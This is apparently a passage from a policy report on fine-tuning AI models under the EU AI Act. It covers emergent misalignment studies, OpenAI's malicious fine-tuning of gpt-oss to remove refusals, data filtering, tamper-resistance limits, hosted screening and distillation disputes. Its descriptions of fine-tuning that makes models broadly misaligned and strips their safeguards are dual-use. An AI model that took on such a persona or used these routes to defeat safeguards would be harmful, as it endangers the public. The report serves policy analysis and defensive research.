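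GPT-4o again became misaligned, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs. They were the only models tested in chat form with more than 200 billion total parameters. Across all 13 models, larger ones tended to show a stronger effect. The sample is small and another language model did the scoring, but the result is worrying for the AI Act, whose systemic-risk class contains the largest models.

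The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. One of these is someone who deliberately gives bad advice, and a model imitating that character is more likely to produce the wrong answers in the training set. Fine-tuning on those answers therefore strengthens the character, and the model takes on the rest of its behaviour too. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They found a feature that is most active on text by morally dubious characters and called it the toxic persona. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

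*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports further interventions that support this explanation. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as an open question, because researchers developed their explanations on different models and set-ups and so can't test them against each other.

### How easily it can be undone

Further fine-tuning often removes the misbehaviour as easily as the original fine-tuning caused it. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original task, reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent.

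Stopping fine-tuning earlier can prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. They couldn't inspect GPT-4o partway through training because OpenAI holds the weights, but making smaller adjustments at each step removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

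*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that stops fine-tuning from strengthening the features responsible for emergent misalignment. The method reduced the misalignment by up to 95 per cent, but the misalignment came back when training continued long enough.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that recovery is as easy as it looks. They repeatedly trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky and then safe financial advice, using 6,000 pairs of answers. At first the model recovered after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one fairly small model, so this doesn't overturn the results on GPT-4o, but it suggests that a customer should test a repaired model before relying on it.

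All these remedies also depend on someone wanting to apply them. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), there are several quick ways to repair a model, but anyone who wants to misalign one on purpose still has an easy way to do it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied deliberate misuse before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing only the version a developer releases is a mistake, because a determined attacker would change it. They therefore made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with other models.

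The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, first to remove the model's refusals and then to improve its skills. The cybersecurity training set had 264 hacking puzzles. For biology, they combined public and private question sets and let the model search the web. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

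The fine-tuned model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's tests, it beat o3, then the company's strongest reasoning model, by one point on one benchmark and scored lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training improved the model's cybersecurity skills very little. It did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from poor time management and poor use of tools, which more training on hacking did little to fix.

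The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. But the researchers hadn't given those models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. Another open-weight model usually scored about as well as gpt-oss did before fine-tuning.

OpenAI's internal threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach that level in either field. Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the release would add little, if anything, to the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

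OpenAI evaluated its own model, though it published the weaknesses of its method. The training data was limited, the software around the model was simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An attacker with more data and better software might have made the model more capable.

### Whether that conclusion still holds

The conclusion was about a model that matched or trailed o3, and much stronger models have come out since. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured came in April 2026, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that AISI puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capability. With that lag, they would have reached the April level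 between August and November 2026.

Open-weight models also seem to have become much better at hacking since gpt-oss, judging by the results of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though those tests differ from OpenAI's. Extra training on hacking achieved almost nothing with gpt-oss, mainly because the model lacked the general ability to carry out long tasks. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so it would be unsafe to assume that such training would still achieve so little.

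Another problem with the argument from existing competitors is that open-weight models can become very dangerous in small steps if every developer releases a model because a slightly weaker one is already available. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued.

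Their method remains useful even though the result is out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires testing it after malicious fine-tuning. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider of an open-weight model should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but it is hard to see how the provider could do that without fine-tuning the model.

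### Removing dangerous material before training

Another approach is to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model got all the data. For others, the researchers removed documents related to biological threats, using a keyword list and, in some versions, a small classifier that checked the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. Running the classifier added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

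The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, scoring close to chance on the hardest version of the test, but no worse in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models still knew far less about biological threats than the unfiltered one, and ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

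The researchers say 10,000 steps isn't very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone who can run that many steps can probably run more. The researchers think good data would be harder for an attacker to get, since the public collection they used, together with related data and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding a defence after pre-training helped, but no combination of the two held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the information. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from many sources. The models tested were also far below the systemic-risk class. They were trained with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below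 even the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI cut some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's knowledge.

### Training weights to resist change

A developer can also train a finished model so that later fine-tuning has less effect on it. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in independent tests the best have lasted only several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the same figure. To try to settle such disagreements, *TamperBench* runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

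A routine fine-tuning job takes about several hundred steps. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, each step covered about 33,000 tokens, so the water company's 15 million tokens of letters and replies would take about 460 steps. The company could also weaken a safeguard without trying to. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text.

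### Screening in hosted fine-tuning

A company that hosts fine-tuning can check both the training data and the finished model, as OpenAI did for reinforcement fine-tuning, but the experiments on GPT-4o suggest that checking the data isn't enough. Betley's team fine-tuned the model on insecure code through OpenAI's public service, so whatever checks OpenAI had at the time didn't stop them. Wang and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, warn that incorrect data that looks innocent may get past safeguards designed to catch malicious data.

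Testing the finished model should work better. If 6 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, a host that reads 50 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But a test made up only of dangerous requests would measure refusals and could miss the misalignment.

The host can also look inside the model, because it holds the weights. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. That could give a host early warning, although they tried it only on a known kind of misalignment. None of these experiments measured how many harmful jobs a commercial service catches, so we can't compare hosted screening with the other defences, which were measured by how many fine-tuning steps they withstood.

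A host can keep filtering a model's answers however much a customer fine-tunes the model. But if the model's weights are open, users can run it themselves without the filters.

### How little compute it took

Most of these changes took a minute fraction of the compute in the one-third criterion. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but Schreiber and Goldstein use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. If each of the 6,000 examples of insecure code was 500 tokens long, training on them once took:

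6 × 200 billion × 3 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If GPT-4o's training compute was exactly at the systemic-risk threshold, the one-third threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 900,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. The table compares this experiment with two others, again assuming 500 tokens per example for GPT-4o.

| Experiment | Further training | Compute as a share of the one-third line | Result |
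|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6,000 examples of insecure code | About 1 part in 900,000 | Broad misbehaviour |
| Wang and colleagues, misaligned GPT-4o | About 120 examples of secure code | About 1 part in 46 million | Misbehaviour almost gone |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model | 305 million tokens on biology | About 1 part in 600 | Most of the missing knowledge still missing |

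The critics of the criterion are therefore right that a modifier can change how a model behaves while using far less compute than the threshold. But the experiments suggest that the compute used in fine-tuning is a better guide to changes in capabilities than to changes in behaviour. A few thousand examples changed how GPT-4o answered, whereas far more training failed to restore the missing biology knowledge, and OpenAI's specialists barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability.

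The attacker in OpenAI's study is an exception, because their budget could reach the Commission's threshold for becoming a provider. A third of the chip hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b is about 700,000. At $2 per chip hour, this would cost $1.4 million, or about $4.6 million if reinforcement learning achieved only 15 per cent utilisation. However, an attacker who became a provider this way would be unlikely to notify the AI Office.

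### From test results to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that current ways of managing AI risks are improving but insufficient. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Systematic data on how often AI causes harm, and how severe that harm is, is still limited for most risks.

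Experiments on fine-tuning can overstate or understate the danger. A model that talks about taking over the world when a researcher asks an odd question may never harm a customer who uses it to sort invoices. Another model could pass every test for open malice and still give bad medical advice. A high score on questions about viruses doesn't show that someone could make one, since that also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The tests can also underestimate the danger because real attackers may have better data or more patience than the researchers.

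The number of people who could carry out such an attack is also uncertain. For the largest open-weight models, Tse and colleagues expect the risk of malicious fine-tuning to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one group has fine-tuned a model and shared it, others need only enough hardware to run it.

Evidence of actual harm would have to come from incidents. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office. A company that hosts a model can look for incidents in its records, but the developer of an open-weight model will often learn of one only if someone else reports it.

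## Why developers restrict or offer fine-tuning

OpenAI told customers that it was closing its fine-tuning service because newer models need fine-tuning less. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's May 2026 email to developers, in which OpenAI wrote that models like GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

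OpenAI's public list of retired models and services includes the timetable for the closure but no reason for it. Customers and commentators have suggested reasons, such as a shortage of chips, but these are guesses. Other developers have explained their restrictions in more detail, mostly citing misuse and rivals who copy their models.

### When prompting is enough

OpenAI used to strongly recommend fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), it promised better performance and accuracy from custom versions. A year later, according to Sawers, it made fine-tuning one of its seven lessons for companies adopting AI, comparing an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

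Its new view is plausible for tone, layout and format. If a model reliably follows a page of instructions, the water company doesn't need 5,000 sample letters to teach it the house style. The argument is weaker for tasks that depend on judgement that is hard to write down, such as sorting complaints into categories that only experienced staff can tell apart.

Whether prompting is also cheaper depends on how often a customer uses the model. OpenAI once advertised a case in which fine-tuning was cheaper. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the tokens in its prompts by 80 per cent. It then went from fewer than one million messages a month to about 20 million.

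Suppose the water company sends 3,000 tokens of instructions and sample replies with every letter, and fine-tuning saves 80 per cent of them, or 2,400 tokens. Its training run took 15 million tokens. If a training token costs ten times as much as a prompt token, and the fine-tuned model costs no more to use than the original, the company recovers its money after:

10 × 15 million ÷ 2,400 = 62,500 letters

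A utility that answers 10,000 letters a month would reach that point in just over six months, while one that answers 1,000 would need more than five years. OpenAI may therefore be right about most of its customers but wrong about the heaviest users. One customer in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that OpenAI's new models had become much more expensive in 2026, which makes long prompts cost more.

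Sawers cites two people in the industry who broadly agree with OpenAI. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, says fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, thinks a few specialised companies now train models more than ever while everyone else improves the prompts and software around them. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for that second approach, so neither Tessl nor Arize is neutral.

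### Models that soon go out of date

The five-year example also shows why fine-tuning is less attractive when models are short-lived. A customer has to recover the cost of training before the developer retires the base model, and OpenAI now retires models faster than it used to. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's list of model retirements.

| Model | Version date | Shutdown date | Approximate lifetime |
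|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |

A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4o soon after its release had more than two years to benefit from the work. If a model lasted 12 months, the customer would have to collect data, train and test the new version, and earn back the cost in that time. Even before the developer retires the model, a newer one may do the job better without fine-tuning.

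OpenAI hasn't cited the short lifetimes of its base models as a reason, but they would still reduce demand for fine-tuning. They are also partly OpenAI's choice, since it could keep base models running for longer if it wanted to keep its fine-tuning customers.

### What it costs to run many versions

A hosted service has to store, test and run a separate version of the model for each customer. If each version were a full copy of a dense model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the host would have to load 200 gigabytes onto its chips whenever a customer sent a request. Adapters reduce this to a gigabyte or two. But chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together, which is harder when each customer needs a different adapter. The host must also keep the old base model running for customers who have fine-tuned it, after most others have switched to newer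 models.

Automated testing probably adds little to a host's costs. Suppose a host asks 100,000 fine-tuned models 100 questions in each of the 13 categories that OpenAI tested, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. That comes to 130 billion tokens, or about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP on the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model. Training that model took about 460 times as much compute. Human review is more expensive. If a specialist spent one hour on each model, the reviews would take about 60 people working full time for a year.

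Customers suspected from the start that OpenAI was restricting fine-tuning because of cost. One, in the post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the company wanted to save money. Another thought it had given up on fine-tuning until Stargate, its data-centre programme, gave it chips to spare. Neither had inside information, but OpenAI's other decisions that spring make cost a reasonable guess. Four weeks after the fine-tuning notice, OpenAI announced that it would also close Agent Builder, reusable prompts and its dashboard for testing models. None of these tools changes a model's weights, so the particular dangers of fine-tuning can't explain their closure. OpenAI seems to have been cutting back its developer tools in general.

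### Misuse and restricted launches

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a modifier can make a model more dangerous by improving its capabilities or weakening its safeguards. Either can happen by accident. The experiments on GPT-4o support the concern about safeguards, since researchers changed the model's behaviour with a few thousand examples and OpenAI's screening didn't stop them.

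Developers take the risk of misuse seriously, but they can restrict fine-tuning without closing the service. OpenAI accepted only verified organisations for reinforcement fine-tuning and blocked models that failed its tests. Microsoft requires each customer to get approval before training GPT-5.

Developers have gone further with their strongest models and restricted who can use them at all. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to a law firm's commentary published by Mondaq, the company wanted to prevent misuse and give defenders time to adapt to new threats. The law firm notes that developers used to limit access mainly for commercial reasons, by selling their best models as premium products. Anthropic's stated reasons are different, although a restricted launch can also make a product more valuable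 to the partners who get it.

OpenAI similarly limits the cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra. When it announced the retirement of GPT-5.5's cyber preview in November 2026, it recommended "the most capable cyber model available to you" as a replacement, which implies that different customers have access to different models.

A developer that won't let ordinary customers ask a model to find software vulnerabilities is unlikely to let them train the model to do so. But it could offer fine-tuning to customers once it has checked who they are and what they do, as Microsoft does with GPT-5. The restricted launches therefore show that developers give more access to customers they trust, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse to fine-tune these models for a trusted partner.

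It is also hard to tell how much misuse the restrictions prevent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of copying, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, and these models were available for only part of the period.

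### Rivals who train on a model's outputs

Developers also want to stop competitors from copying their models by training on the outputs (distillation). The dispute in 2026 was about distilling another company's model without permission, not about developers distilling their own models into smaller ones, which is uncontroversial.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said the developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

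According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to their requests and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

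OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, it had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and accused seven Chinese laboratories in all (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and kept the answers as training data.

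These are one side's claims, based on logs that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in them, because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for export controls on chips. China has rejected the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back a competitor and says that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment.

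Tian is right that distillation is common, and it isn't always clear when it becomes illegitimate. Fortune (2026) raised the same question about the February accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from several models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, in the early training of its own model. Anthropic's complaint is stronger than a general objection to distillation because it alleges the use of false accounts and breaches of the company's terms.

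Whether or not the accusations are true, closing a fine-tuning service wouldn't stop this kind of copying. The copier needs only outputs, which any customer can collect by sending prompts. It may not even need an account. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The countermeasures Anthropic lists don't involve fine-tuning. It tries to detect suspicious patterns of prompts, checks certain kinds of account more carefully, shares information with other companies and is looking for ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training.

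Fear of copying is a much better reason to keep weights private. A rival with the weights wouldn't need thousands of false accounts. It could run the model without limits, see the exact probability of every token and train the model directly.

Copying a model through its outputs also falls outside the AI Act's rules on modification. A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers doesn't change Claude, so it is the provider of its own model rather than a downstream modifier, and the one-third criterion doesn't apply. The company also wouldn't have to count the compute Anthropic used to train Claude, since the Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a parent model.

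### Reasons to offer fine-tuning

A developer that offers fine-tuning can charge for the training and then for every request to the finished model. After Indeed fine-tuned an OpenAI model, its prompts became 80 per cent shorter, but it sent at least 20 times as many messages, so its total use of prompt tokens would have risen at least fourfold. OpenAI chose this example to promote its service, and Indeed might have expanded anyway, but the example shows how a feature that makes each request cheaper can still increase sales. Customers also find it harder to switch providers, because they can't take the weights of a hosted fine-tuned model with them.

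Some customers, such as banks, hospitals and engineering firms, also have knowledge that isn't on the public internet. Williams and colleagues argue that the original developers of large models are unlikely to have the capacity or expertise to adapt them to every sector. To make their models work well in specialised fields, developers need either outside modifiers or a custom programme like the one OpenAI has offered.

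Competition from open-weight models also pushes closed developers to offer fine-tuning. If OpenAI turns a customer away, that customer can still fine-tune an open-weight model with an adapter. A small model may be good enough for narrow tasks, as CoStar found when it chose Ministral-3B. This pressure should be greatest where customers need cheap, specialised models and least where they need the most capable model available.

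Developers trying to catch up with the market leaders can gain more from wide adoption than from selling access. Each company that builds on an open-weight model adds tools, expertise and publicity, and makes the developer's next model easier to sell. Market leaders have less to gain, because customers already come to them, and more to lose from cheap copies. This would explain why Chinese developers release open-weight models that compete with closed American ones, and why Moonshot adopted a stricter licence for K3 as its models improved. It doesn't explain why Meta began to keep its best models closed while it was trying to catch up.

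In Europe, some customers want AI that they can run and control themselves, either to protect sensitive data or to avoid depending on American companies. Mistral's licence for Large 4 suits them because it lets them train and use the model on their own machines. Google's offer to run fine-tuning on servers in the EU seems aimed at the same concern, but it doesn't give customers control of the model, because Google still owns the weights. Neither product shows how large the demand is.

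### Whether the Act pushes developers to close

Williams and colleagues warned in March 2025 that rules for original developers could make those developers "overly restrictive" towards modifiers. Their examples included requiring developers to block fine-tuning that uses more than a tenth of the original compute, or to run extra checks before allowing it. They also gave the examples of requiring developers to vet customers and to cut off anyone who trained a model on data about weapons.

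The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which appeared four months later, contains no such limit on modification. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, a group that the European Commission describes as small. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the chapter, expect downstream modifiers to exist, and ask signatories to cooperate with them in assessing risks and to tell them how to report serious incidents.

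The most relevant rule, Measure 5.1, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer releases the model. Its examples of suitable safeguards include "limiting API access to vetted users" and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". These are only examples, and the word "initially" shows that the drafters were thinking of a delay, with publication still possible later.

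For open weights, Measure 5.1 is nonetheless hard to meet, because hostile fine-tuning soon defeats the defences tested so far. A developer's best argument is that the model would pose an acceptable risk even without safeguards, which is roughly what OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. This argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

Measure 4.2 requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks become unacceptable, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A developer that releases open weights should assume that somebody will do this.

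Commitment 6, by contrast, gives signatories a reason to release a model's weights. They must protect the model against theft only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted", so publication ends one of their more expensive duties. A closed model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model, which means that a strong open-weight release reduces the security duties of competitors with weaker models.

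Losing the open-source exemptions probably has little effect on whether developers release the weights of systemic-risk models. These models get no exemption whether their weights are open or closed, so the Act doesn't reward developers for releasing weights, but it doesn't penalise them for it either. Complying with the duties that the exemptions would have removed also costs very little compared with a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

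Hosted fine-tuning is easier to reconcile with the Code. The drafters treat "versions fine-tuned for different purposes" as versions of the same model. A developer must redo a model's safety assessment and update its report to the AI Office before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the assessment. The water company's adapter is unlikely to be such a change. The Code doesn't require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, so the developer could assess its fine-tuning service once, including the screening and the limits on job size, and treat thousands of routine jobs as covered.

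A custom fine-tuning programme with trillions of tokens might well change the model's capabilities enough to need its own full assessment, which the developer would pay for if it keeps control of the weights. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to keep hosted fine-tuning light and to think hard before publishing weights, but much less reason to close an ordinary fine-tuning service. Keeping fine-tuning light would also leave most modifiers far below the one-third criterion.

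Mondaq describes the Mythos launch as Anthropic, which signed the Code, doing what the Code suggests, and expects other developers to adopt controlled access as a way of complying. The measures do match, but Anthropic's stated concern was cybercrime, and a developer with that concern would probably have chosen vetted access even without an EU AI law. Staged release was already a familiar idea when the drafters included it in the Code, so the resemblance may mean that the Code reflects what cautious developers do.

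### Which reasons fit the timing

Low demand and high running costs best explain OpenAI's withdrawal. They fit its stated reason, its closure of other developer tools, and the gradual phase-out, which gave active customers eight more months. If OpenAI had considered the service dangerous, it would probably have closed it sooner. Misuse is also a poor explanation for withdrawing GPT-4.1, which was much weaker than the models OpenAI was selling to ordinary customers by then.

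OpenAI's explanation is incomplete, because newer models at Google and Microsoft have presumably also become better at following instructions, yet both companies expanded fine-tuning. Google opened its recent Flash models to it in autumn 2026, and Microsoft expanded its GPT-5 offer in the same month that OpenAI began to withdraw. Sawers reported that Claude could still be fine-tuned through Amazon's cloud, but didn't say which version. All these services run on the platforms of large cloud companies, which mainly rent out computing and already host many models for their customers. Fine-tuning brings these companies extra business from the same machines, whereas OpenAI had to run it as a separate product on chips that it could use for other things. No company has confirmed this explanation, but it accounts for more of the known decisions than the others do.

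Concern about misuse fits better with how developers treat their strongest models. Microsoft's approval process, Anthropic's vetting of partners and OpenAI's tiered cyber access all became stricter as capabilities increased. But commercial caution would produce much the same pattern, since a company's best model is also its most valuable.

The evidence that the Act causes developers to restrict fine-tuning is weak. OpenAI's withdrawal applies worldwide, and its published notice doesn't mention EU law or treat any region differently. A developer that wants to limit its exposure to European rules can exclude European users, as Meta did in some licences. GPT-4.1 didn't have to comply with the Act until August 2027, so OpenAI had no urgent legal reason to stop customers from training it in January. Google extended its fine-tuning service in October and November 2026, after the Commission had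 gained the power to enforce the rules.

The AI Act's duties for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025. GPT-5, released five days later, was the first generation that OpenAI never opened to fine-tuning on its own platform. Given the timing, the Act could have contributed to that decision. But OpenAI later allowed Microsoft to offer GPT-5 fine-tuning, even though OpenAI keeps its duties as the original provider when a partner hosts the model.

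Public documents can't settle why developers restrict or offer fine-tuning, because companies choose which reasons to publish. OpenAI would have little to gain by telling customers that serving them was unprofitable or that its lawyers were worried, so its silence about EU law doesn't prove that the law played no part. A stated reason can also be true without being the decisive one. Much better evidence would include internal documents comparing the options and figures on how many customers used the service, what it cost and how often they tried to misuse it.

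The AI Office may eventually learn some of developers' reasons. Signatories must send it a report on each systemic-risk model that describes the versions on sale, the safeguards and why they consider the risks acceptable. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The report could show that a developer considered fine-tuning too dangerous to offer, but the developer wouldn't have to disclose that the service was losing money.

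## Companies that have trained heavily on another developer's model

At least one company seems to have passed the one-third threshold. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and, by its own account, added about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used. On those figures, Cursor would count as a provider under the Commission's criterion. Its models' training compute is probably also above 10²⁵ FLOP, although K2.5's was probably below.

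### How the Kimi base came to light

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own new model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post didn't mention Kimi, and credits users with spotting that Composer 2 was built on it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees instead.

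The next day Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed it on X. In the post, quoted by Dataconomy, he wrote that only about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model. The rest went into Cursor's own training, which he said was why the model's test results were so different from Kimi's. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake.

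In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor on its continued pre-training and "high-compute" reinforcement learning. It added that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor was more open about Composer 2.5, which it released on 18 May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, names the same K2.5 checkpoint as the starting point. On its product page, Cursor says 85 per cent of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, leaving 15 per cent for the base.

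Nobody outside Cursor can check either number, and the company had a reason to emphasise its own contribution both times. Robinson was answering people who thought Cursor had put its name on someone else's model, and the 85 per cent figure comes from a sales page.

### What Cursor did to the model

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) supports the claim that the training was heavy, though its account of the training doesn't include a total in FLOP. The company chose K2.5 after also considering GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It then continued pre-training the model on a large collection of data, mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with passages of up to 256,000 tokens and a little supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

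Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor updated all the weights instead of training an adapter. Training used chips in three regions of the world, and the simulated sessions ran on a separate fleet of virtual machines.

Cursor had first tested its training method on a much smaller Qwen model. It made three versions with different amounts of continued pre-training, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had learned more from the continued pre-training also did better after the reinforcement learning, which gave the company a reason to spend heavily on both stages.

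On CursorBench, Cursor's own test of programming tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for K2.5 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. The gain on public tests is less consistent. In Cursor's set-up, Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, up from 47.3 for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, well above the 65.1 that Cursor measured for K2.5 but barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for it.

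Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Cursor therefore also measured the best result from several attempts, which improved during training along with the average. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, which is the kind of change in capabilities that the one-third criterion is meant to indicate.

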